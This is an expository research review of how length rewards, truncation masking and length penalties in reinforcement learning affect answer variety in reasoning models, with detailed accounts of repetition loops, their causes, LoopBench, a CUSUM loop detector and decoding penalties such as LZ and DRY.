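Wang and colleagues tracked entropy during training, along with a "global distinct count" that covers the whole training run instead of a single chain. With plain GSPO, entropy dropped quickly and the count levelled off. When they combined the length reward with the repetition penalty, the count kept growing and entropy stayed much higher. Neither run had a separate entropy bonus. The run with longer chains therefore kept more variety, which is evidence against a simple rule that longer chains make answers more alike.

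The entropy result is stronger than the global count, which Wang and colleagues do not define. If the count includes every different ten-token run since training began, it can never fall, and longer chains will raise it faster even if the eight answers to each question are nearly identical. Entropy is an average per token, so it doesn't rise automatically with length, but it can rise because of new wording as well as new methods.

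Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each AIME and AMC problem, enough to calculate pass@k, but they report only average accuracy. Pass@k would have helped test their conclusion that the method prevents mode collapse and helps the model discover rare correct answers. That conclusion is plausible, but they haven't shown it directly.

The length reward probably did more to preserve entropy than the penalty did. When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 0.6, entropy fell faster. Plain GSPO learns nothing from questions the model always fails. On those questions, the length reward may preserve entropy by making the model's usual short failures less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers.

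### Masking truncated answers

An experiment on programming problems suggests the opposite. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with a reward only for correct code. To encourage longer answers, they masked truncated ones, meaning they set the advantage to zero for answers that reached the maximum length. When they masked more of these answers, answer length grew faster and came closer to the limit, while variety across answers fell faster and settled at a lower level.

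Their final method uses a conditional mask, which applies to an answer only if:

- it has reached the maximum length;
- it is correct or incomplete, as opposed to finished and wrong;
- its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them;
- a random draw selects it, with a probability such as 30%.

Masking 30% of the eligible answers made answers lengthen about as fast as masking every truncated answer. Training was also more stable than with no mask or a full mask, and final accuracy was higher.

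The comparison of the last two 128-token blocks is meant to ensure that training still penalises loops. Taken literally, it detects only loops whose length divides 128 evenly. The two blocks are identical if the model repeats a 32-token passage to the end, but they differ if the passage is 50 tokens long, because each block then starts at a different point in it. The mask could therefore exempt an answer stuck in such a loop from the penalty.

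The mask also changes the balance between rewards and penalties. It acts after the advantage calculation, so truncated answers still lower the group's mean. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the other six are truncated and masked. Each correct answer keeps its advantage of 1.73, but the failures get 0 instead of −0.58, so training reinforces the correct answers without penalizing the failures. This may explain the loss of variety. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on correct answers tended to lower entropy. Li, Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

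The measure of variety was a pooled ratio, which is the number of different 4-grams in eight answers to the same question divided by the total number of 4-grams in those answers. Repetition within each answer lowers this ratio too. For example, eight answers of 2,000 tokens might have a pooled ratio of 0.60. If each answer grows to 4,000 tokens by repeating a new 50-token passage of its own, the ratio drops to 0.31, although the answers are no more alike than before.

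In these experiments, longer answers usually went with more variety, and masking was the exception. When Li, Huang and colleagues raised the output limit, answers became longer and the ratio was higher. The same happened when they removed the penalty for drifting from the original model and let token probabilities rise further in each update. A low limit early in training had the opposite effect, and the model remained less varied even after they raised the limit.

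### Rewards for shorter answers

Rewarding short answers can also make answers less varied. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* (Yuan, Xie et al., 2025) tested the length reward of Kimi k1.5, whose developers had used it only late in training. Within a group of answers, the reward falls from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest, except that a wrong answer never gets more than 0. If all the answers are wrong, the reward favours the shortest ones, the opposite of what a reward for long answers does.

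Yuan and colleagues applied this reward from the start of training on logic puzzles. Every 50 steps, they averaged three measures of variety, based on meaning, distinct n-grams and sentence structure. Variety gradually declined when the reward had a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 1, answers shrank to an average of 33 tokens by the end and accuracy was 9%, compared with 79% without a length reward.

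Yuan and colleagues preserved variety, even with a weight of 1, by making two changes to the reward. They applied it only to correct answers, and they gave the full bonus to any correct answer within 200 tokens of the shortest correct one. Ordinary training can also reduce variety, so the contrast between the two versions is more informative than the decline under the original reward. The contrast suggests that the harm came from constantly pushing all answers, including wrong ones, to be as short as possible. With a third change, which suspended the reward whenever accuracy fell too far below its best level, the model reached 93% accuracy with answers of 535 tokens.

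Luo and colleagues found that stronger length penalties lowered entropy in a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their figures show very little harm to pass@k, although they write that a length penalty "consistently degrades" it. Pass@16 fell from 80.0% to 76.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem out of 30. It fell by 0.2 points on two easier benchmarks and did not change on the other three. An entropy bonus on difficult questions restored the lost AIME 2024 problem, and with one version of the bonus the model solved two more problems on AIME 2025.

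*Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) argues that shortening a chain of thought inherently reduces entropy. Even if it usually does, the model doesn't necessarily lose useful variety. In *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a model trained with a length penalty had a higher pass@k than its baseline at every k from 1 to 16, on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. *ExpThink* reports that its shortened answers varied more in length between attempts. A majority vote over 512 of these answers per problem reached 50.0% on AIME 2024, while the original model stopped improving at 33.3% after 16 attempts.

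A wider spread in length is weak evidence that answers are more varied. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), answers averaged around 1,000 tokens after training without a bonus for correct answers of unusual length, with a standard deviation of 600–800. With the bonus, the average was 1,500–2,500 and the standard deviation 1,200–1,400. The paper calls the first result severe mode collapse. But the standard deviation was 60–80% of the mean without the bonus and roughly 50–90% with it, so most of the difference in spread may just reflect longer answers.

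### Length and variety measured together

Nohara and colleagues compared length and variety most directly. For each problem, they grouped the sampled answers by final result and calculated the share outside the largest group, which they call mode leakage. If 40 of 64 answers give the same result, the leakage is 24/64, or 37.5%.

Among the models that wrote the longest answers, mode leakage rose with length. For Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, it rose over the whole range of lengths. In three other combinations of model and benchmark, it was high for the shortest answers, lowest near the length with the best accuracy, and high again for the longest. Nohara and colleagues explain that the models with short answers did not produce any one result consistently, while those with long answers usually produced the correct result most often but gave other results more frequently.

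Longer chains therefore went with more varied results, but much of this variety was mistakes. Mode leakage also doesn't measure differences in method, since 64 attempts can reach the same result in many different ways. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) has the same limitation, because it compared models' final answers with the chain of thought switched on and off. Switching it off did not restore variety, so the loss must have come from training rather than from writing out the reasoning.

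None of these experiments changes only a length reward and then counts the different approaches among a model's correct answers. To separate mode collapse from padding, such an experiment would also have to measure repetition within each chain. Li, Huang and colleagues combined the two in a single ratio, while Wang and colleagues measured repetition within chains but not how similar the answers to a given question were. Their entropy comparison covers only plain GSPO and the full method, so it also remains unclear how a length reward without a repetition penalty affects variety across answers.

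## Repetition loops in released reasoning models

Reasoning models fall into repetition loops even when their developers did not reward length. When a model can't find the next step, repeating an earlier one is often the easiest way to continue, and a length reward reinforces this repetition. Two studies, from December 2025 and January 2026, measured loops in released models and looked for their causes.

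### Loop rates by size, teacher and difficulty

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, all from 2025, on the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), and at 1 it samples tokens according to the probabilities it computed. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

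| Model | Parameters | Answers with a loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 43% |
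| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 45% |

Within each family, smaller models looped more. The OpenThinker3 models are students trained on chains of thought written by their teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, but the smaller student looped more than seven times as often. Pipis and colleagues therefore conclude that loops come largely from what a student fails to learn.

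Most models also looped more on harder problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped 51% of the time on the hardest third of problems and 13% of the time on the easiest third. Phi-4 hardly looped before Microsoft trained it on chains of thought to make Phi-4-reasoning.

These figures depend on the strict rule. When Pipis and colleagues instead counted any answer in which the same 10-token sequence appeared at least ten times, QwQ-32B's looping rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read answers that only this looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using one long expression. Wang and colleagues' training penalty uses almost the same looser rule. Their limit of 8,192 tokens leaves less room for harmless repeats, but the penalty may still have applied to a good many chains of thought that weren't looping.

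### Why going back is easier than going on

Suppose a student model learns from chains in which the teacher sometimes takes the next step of a proof and sometimes restates what it has already established. Restating is easy to learn because the text is already in the chain. The next step is harder to learn, and if the student can't predict which of several possible steps is right, it has to spread its probability over all of them.

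Pipis and colleagues prove this for an extreme case. There are n equally common situations, each with its own correct step, and the student can't tell the situations apart. The teacher goes back with probability p and takes the correct step with probability 1 − p. Training minimises the average loss

$$-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

where q₀ is the student's probability of going back and q₁ to qₙ are its probabilities for the n forward steps. The minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. The student therefore copies the teacher's rate of going back exactly, but divides the teacher's probability of progress by n.

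With p = 0.3 and five possible forward steps, each forward step gets 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. Going back is then the most likely single step, so the student always goes back at temperature 0, even though it goes forward 70% of the time at temperature 1. Three possible forward steps are enough for this, since 0.7 / 3 ≈ 0.23 is below 0.3.

To test whether a real network behaves this way, they trained a small 85-million-parameter model to find a path through a graph. A start node leads to a central node, from which five separate paths branch off, one of which ends at the goal. The prompt lists all the connections. The training examples are walks that take a correct step with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the central node is hard, because everywhere else there is just one way forward.

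At temperature 0, the network often went back and forth between the start and the centre. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while picking a path at random would have reached it in 20%. With shorter paths, which make the right choice easier to learn, the loops disappeared. Smaller networks looped even on the short paths, going back about ten times per walk with two layers and 53 times with one. (After a reader pointed out an error in how these experiments handled padding, Pipis and colleagues retrained the networks. Some results changed, but the main conclusions did not.)

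Pipis and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real chain of thought. In an AIME problem, twelve letters are paired up to form six two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The smaller OpenThinker3 model counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order, and never stopped. Pipis and colleagues cut the chain off just before this final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 found a useful new insight in 1 of the student's 50 continuations and in 34 of the teacher's.

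This makes repetition an easy way for a model to earn a length reward, because training only has to reinforce something the model already does occasionally. Suppose a model loops in 5% of its attempts at a question it can't solve. A group of eight attempts then has a 34% chance of containing at least one loop, and the looping answer will usually be the longest. If the reward keeps rising with length, that answer gets the largest advantage.

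### Repeating the same mistake

Models can also loop while still working through a problem. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the smaller OpenThinker3 model made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. It then made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction about five more times.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a different set of walks. In these, the walker picks one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end and, if it doesn't find the goal, returns to the centre and picks again. A perfect student would give each path a probability of 20% every time. The trained network came close, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. On 80% of consecutive visits to the centre, it ranked the same path first. At temperature 0 it therefore kept choosing that path and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

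Copying can't fully explain why the network repeated its earlier choice, because the path it ranked second, which it never takes at temperature 0, also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits.

In a harder version with ten paths, a path that has just failed can become the network's most likely next choice. The training walks take the correct path half the time and each of four wrong paths 12.5% of the time. Once the network has tried a wrong path, it can recognise that path and gives it the same 12.5% probability as in training. If it can't tell the other nine apart, it splits the remaining 87.5% evenly among them, so each gets only 9.7%. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the heavy looping they saw in this version, where accuracy at temperature 0 was 15%.

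With five paths, training on better examples removed the loops. When the training walks made each path already visited slightly less likely (by 0.1), the network never revisited a path at temperature 0 and always reached the goal. Developers might get a similar benefit from chains of thought in which the teacher tries something new after each failure, but Pipis and colleagues did not test this on a language model.

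### Growing confidence in a repeated text

Once a loop starts, each repetition makes the next one more likely. In the two OpenThinker3 chains described above, the probability of the most likely token rose towards 1 after the final loop began.

A small amount of repetitive training text can produce this effect. Pipis and colleagues replaced 0.1% of the training walks in the first graph task with walks that only went back and forth. The network behaved normally early in a walk, but after several returns it became nearly certain to return again. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6 to 34 and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%.

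If the same holds for language models, a length reward could do lasting harm by reinforcing even a few looping answers. Removing loops from training data would also be worthwhile. *Jais 3* (November 2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports removing 305 records from one set of search-agent data because the agent was stuck repeating tool calls. Those records made up 0.36% of the set, more than three times the share that affected the graph network. Training also included a stage of final token preference optimization, Liquid AI's method for reducing loops.

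### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 questions designed to cause loops. Three of its seven tasks require long calculations, such as computing hundreds of digits of a square root. The other four are puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, that require the model to keep track of many steps. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which the same digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat.

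They ran the open models with three sampling settings. The table gives the share of answers with either kind of loop:

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.1% | 62.0% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 66.9% | 50.0% | 13.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 46.0% | 30.1% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.6% | 29.3% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 62.1% | 22.4% | 25.1% |
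| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.2% | 41.2% | 47.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 47.6% | 41.9% | 43.4% |

These rates are a poor guide to how often the models loop in ordinary use. On AIME 2025, at temperature 0.6, none of the reasoning models looped on more than 10% of the problems. Commercial models looped less often on LoopBench, with rates of 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in their thinking modes, although Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 23.4%. All the reasoning models in the study date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

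Some of the numerical loops may not be errors. One printed question requires √99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a model that correctly writes out the 700 zeros, with each digit as a separate token, would break the 500-token rule. This example contradicts Duan and colleagues' statement that no question requires more than 500 digits. It may be an exception, but numerical loops were about as common in models without reasoning training, which suggests that the calculations themselves cause many of them.

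Statement loops are better evidence about reasoning. At temperature 0.6, they occurred in 4% to 45% of the reasoning models' answers, but in fewer than 3% of answers from base models and ordinary chat models.

Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between model size and the tendency to loop, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Counting the two kinds of loop separately explains part of the difference. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3% while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%, so the total hardly changed. Statement loops also became rarer with size in the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Across model families, training matters more than size. An eight-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped on 15.4% of the questions, about half the rate of Qwen3-8B.

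### Repeated meaning comes before repeated words

Duan and colleagues examined what happens inside two of the models as a loop begins. When the text starts to repeat, entropy drops almost to zero and the probability of the top token jumps. The model's internal state at a given word becomes nearly identical from one repetition to the next. A linear classifier could use these states to tell looping text from normal text with over 99% accuracy.

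Entropy can drop during training because chains loop or because the model's answers to the same question become less varied, which makes mode collapse harder to measure. A chain that loops for half its length will have a much lower average entropy than one without loops, even if the model's answers are all different.

Duan and colleagues also sorted the sentences of a looping chain into 200 clusters, using the model's internal state as a measure of meaning. In their examples, the chain began to cycle through the same few clusters well before any sentence appeared twice. In this phase the model writes sentences such as "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", each followed by an attempt much like the last. Most of the n-grams in this text would be new, so counting repeated n-grams would not reveal the loop until the wording also began to repeat.

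They attribute the persistence of loops to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it chooses the next token. The models they studied attend mostly to the beginning of the text and to about the last 128 tokens. When those recent tokens are all repetitions, little else influences the model's next choice, so it continues the pattern.

Some chains of thought keep repeating the same ideas without ever reaching the stage of repeating exact words. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) fine-tuned three models to review stories, with and without examples of reasoning. In the runs with reasoning, 4,007 answers failed, and 89% of them contained loops of repeated meaning in the chain of thought. The models trained without reasoning nearly always finished. When two of the reasoning models looped on the same story, they got stuck on the same one of the 14 review criteria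 in 86% to 97% of cases, depending on the pair, compared with the 56% to 77% expected by chance. This suggests that certain parts of a task trigger loops in different models. The loops here came from fine-tuning on examples, without any length reward.

Whether such chains count as loops depends on the definition used. The labelling rules in *Right On Q* (2026) require the text itself to repeat with only trivial changes, such as a new number, and exclude a derivation that the model redoes in different words, "however unproductive". *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts an answer as looping if it contains more than 20 self-correction phrases, repeats a step heading or has more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. By that definition, Qwen3-8B looped in 56.8% of its answers to AIME 2025. Duan and colleagues reported 3.3% for a model of the same name on the same problems. The settings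 may also have differed, but loop rates from different papers clearly cannot be compared without their definitions.

Answers that meet the broader definition are correct less often. After reinforcement learning with one kind of rubric-based reward, 48.1% of answers met it, and 24.2% of those were correct, compared with 53.4% of the rest. Scoring each reasoning step separately lowered the loop rate to 26.5%. According to the paper, this is because a model that gets credit for a finished step has less incentive to keep returning to it. Harder problems also cause more loops, so the accuracy gap doesn't show how much the loops themselves reduce accuracy.

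### Detecting a loop before it starts

Since meaning starts to repeat before words do, Duan and colleagues tried to predict statement loops from the model's internal state. They give each sentence a score xᵢ from the linear classifier, where a higher score means that the state looks more like a loop. One high score proves little, because a healthy chain also contains moments of doubt. They therefore add up small shifts over many sentences with a standard method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

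$$S_i = \max\big(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r\big)$$

Here r is the average score in normal chains. The detector raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold h for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

Suppose r = 0.2, h = 2 and the alarm requires three sentences above the threshold. If every sentence scores 0.7, the sum grows by 0.5 each time, passes 2 at the fifth sentence and triggers the alarm at the seventh. A single sentence that scores 1.7 raises the sum to 1.5. If the next three sentences each score −0.3, the sum returns to zero without triggering the alarm.

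Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, with an average lead of 37 to 51 sentences, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal chains, a rate that Duan and colleagues describe as low but that would be a serious problem in practice. Their test used about equal numbers of looping and normal chains. If only 5% of chains loop, and a detector catches 74% of the loops and flags 28% of the normal chains, only 12% of its alarms will be correct.

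The false alarms are also hard to reconcile with the threshold, which was set above the highest sum seen in 50 normal chains. Only about 2% of similar chains should cross it. Either the normal chains in the test were quite different from those 50, or the description leaves something out.

To stop loops, Duan and colleagues inserted a sentence telling the model to conclude and give its answer. With the 7B DeepSeek-R1 student, 80% of looping chains ended within 4,000 tokens when they inserted the sentence after three repetitions, and 88% when they inserted it at the early alarm. They did not measure whether the answers were correct.

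### Phi-4-reasoning before and after reinforcement learning

Microsoft's two Phi-4 models are the closest thing to a test of a length reward among released models. Their loop rates show no consistent change after training with the modified cosine reward. On LoopBench, the rate rose from 41.2% to 41.9% at temperature 0.6, but fell by 5.6 points at temperature 0.1 and by 4.5 points at temperature 1.0. On the AIME problems used by Pipis and colleagues, it rose from 43% to 45%.

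The comparison shows that most of the looping was there before the length reward. It does not isolate the effect of that reward, because the same training stage also rewarded correct answers and penalised repetition, and the three may have offset one another. The length reward was also weak. Neither Pipis and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues trained a language model with and without a length reward, so neither study shows that such a reward causes loops.

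Unlike the other models, the Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. Pipis and colleagues read the answers and found that the models often solved the problem and then got stuck repeating sentences that announced the result, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Models reach that point more often on easier problems. The Qwen3.5-4B model that kept repeating its boxed answer behaved similarly, continuing to write after it had finished the problem.

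### What a higher temperature changes

Developers commonly recommend a temperature of about 0.6 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. The graph task shows why this helps. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the probability is 0.3 for going back and 0.14 for each of five steps forward at temperature 1, the chance of going back rises to 48% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.2. The probability of going back twenty times in a row is about 12% at temperature 0.2 and less than one in a million at 0.5.

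But a higher temperature doesn't make the model better at recognizing the right path. In a version of the graph task whose training walks also explored wrong paths, the network's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect student, and reached the goal only 72% of the time. The OpenThinker3 models likewise stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote longer answers than their teacher. When the model's errors were small, as in the task where all five paths were equally likely, temperature 1 removed nearly all the excess length. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap when the errors are large.

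Random sampling also seems to remove exact copies more readily than it removes returns to a failed idea. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured the share of wrong AIME 2025 answers in which the model resumed from a point it had already ruled out. For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 student, the share was 83% with greedy decoding and still 48% with random sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter student, it was 52% with greedy decoding and 38% with random sampling.

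On LoopBench, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 sharply reduced loops in the DeepSeek-R1 students but made them more common in Phi-4-reasoning, whose numerical loops increased from 27.8% to 38.9%. Duan and colleagues also let the models choose from more candidate tokens at the higher temperature, so not all of the change is due to temperature.

### Decoding penalties

Most systems sample from only some of the possible next tokens. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a limit such as 90%, and discards the rest. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* shows that this can make a loop inescapable. If the loop's next token has a probability of 90% or more, it is the only one kept. Suppose a looping phrase has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%. The model completes another copy 36% of the time when it samples from all tokens, and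 every time with top-p sampling at 90%.

In tests on eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, top-p sampling at 90% locked 71% to 100% of repeated passages in this way, while sampling from the full probabilities locked none. But without the cutoff, Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.6 still looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 outputs, compared with 59 at the developer's recommended settings. The chance of escape at each repetition may be too small to end a loop within a few thousand tokens.

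Decoding penalties lower the probability of text that has already appeared. The simplest kind applies the same penalty to every token the model has used, however often it has used it. Duan and colleagues used a mild one in all their runs with open models, so the LoopBench rates count only the loops that occurred despite it. A fixed penalty can delay a lock, but it stays the same size as the model's confidence in the loop grows. A frequency penalty grows with each use of a token, but in a long chain it eventually makes common words nearly unusable. Ginart and colleagues print part of an answer by QwQ-32B that broke down in this way.

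Their own LZ penalty targets copied passages instead. It uses the previous 512 tokens to calculate how much each possible next token would lengthen the compressed text, then favours tokens that are hard to compress over those that continue a copy. On AIME and graduate-level science questions, it reduced loops to almost zero in QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, even at temperature 0, without lowering accuracy. The best fixed penalties left loops in up to about 4% of answers. The LZ penalty slowed generation by less than 1%.

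With the settings used in the paper, the LZ penalty can shift the odds between a looping token and a new one by a factor of about 15 at most. A looping token with a probability of 99.9% would still have a probability above 98% after the penalty. The penalty therefore probably works by breaking loops early, before the looping tokens become that likely.

DRY, the decoding penalty that lowered reasoning accuracy, grows with the length of the copied text. But it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so it can fail to stop loops made of short lines. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* found 199 loops that continued despite DRY in free generation with six models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 2026. None had more than seven tokens between two of the marks that restart the count.

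The paper's alternative counts how often the same 24 tokens have been followed by the same next token, and triples the penalty with each repetition. Derivations reuse short expressions all the time but rarely the same 24 tokens, which may be why accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems stayed normal. Of 1,800 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, 92 contained a loop and only one ran to the length limit. Under DRY, 167 contained a loop.

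All these penalties detect exact copies, so a model can avoid them by repeating the same reasoning in new words. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) suppressed exact loops by editing the models. The larger models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, then mostly responded to difficult factual questions with endless self-correction instead. One model spent thousands of tokens trying to give the title of a television episode, and wrote "I am looping" while doing so. Adding a decoding penalty helped more chains end, but the model still could not give the title.
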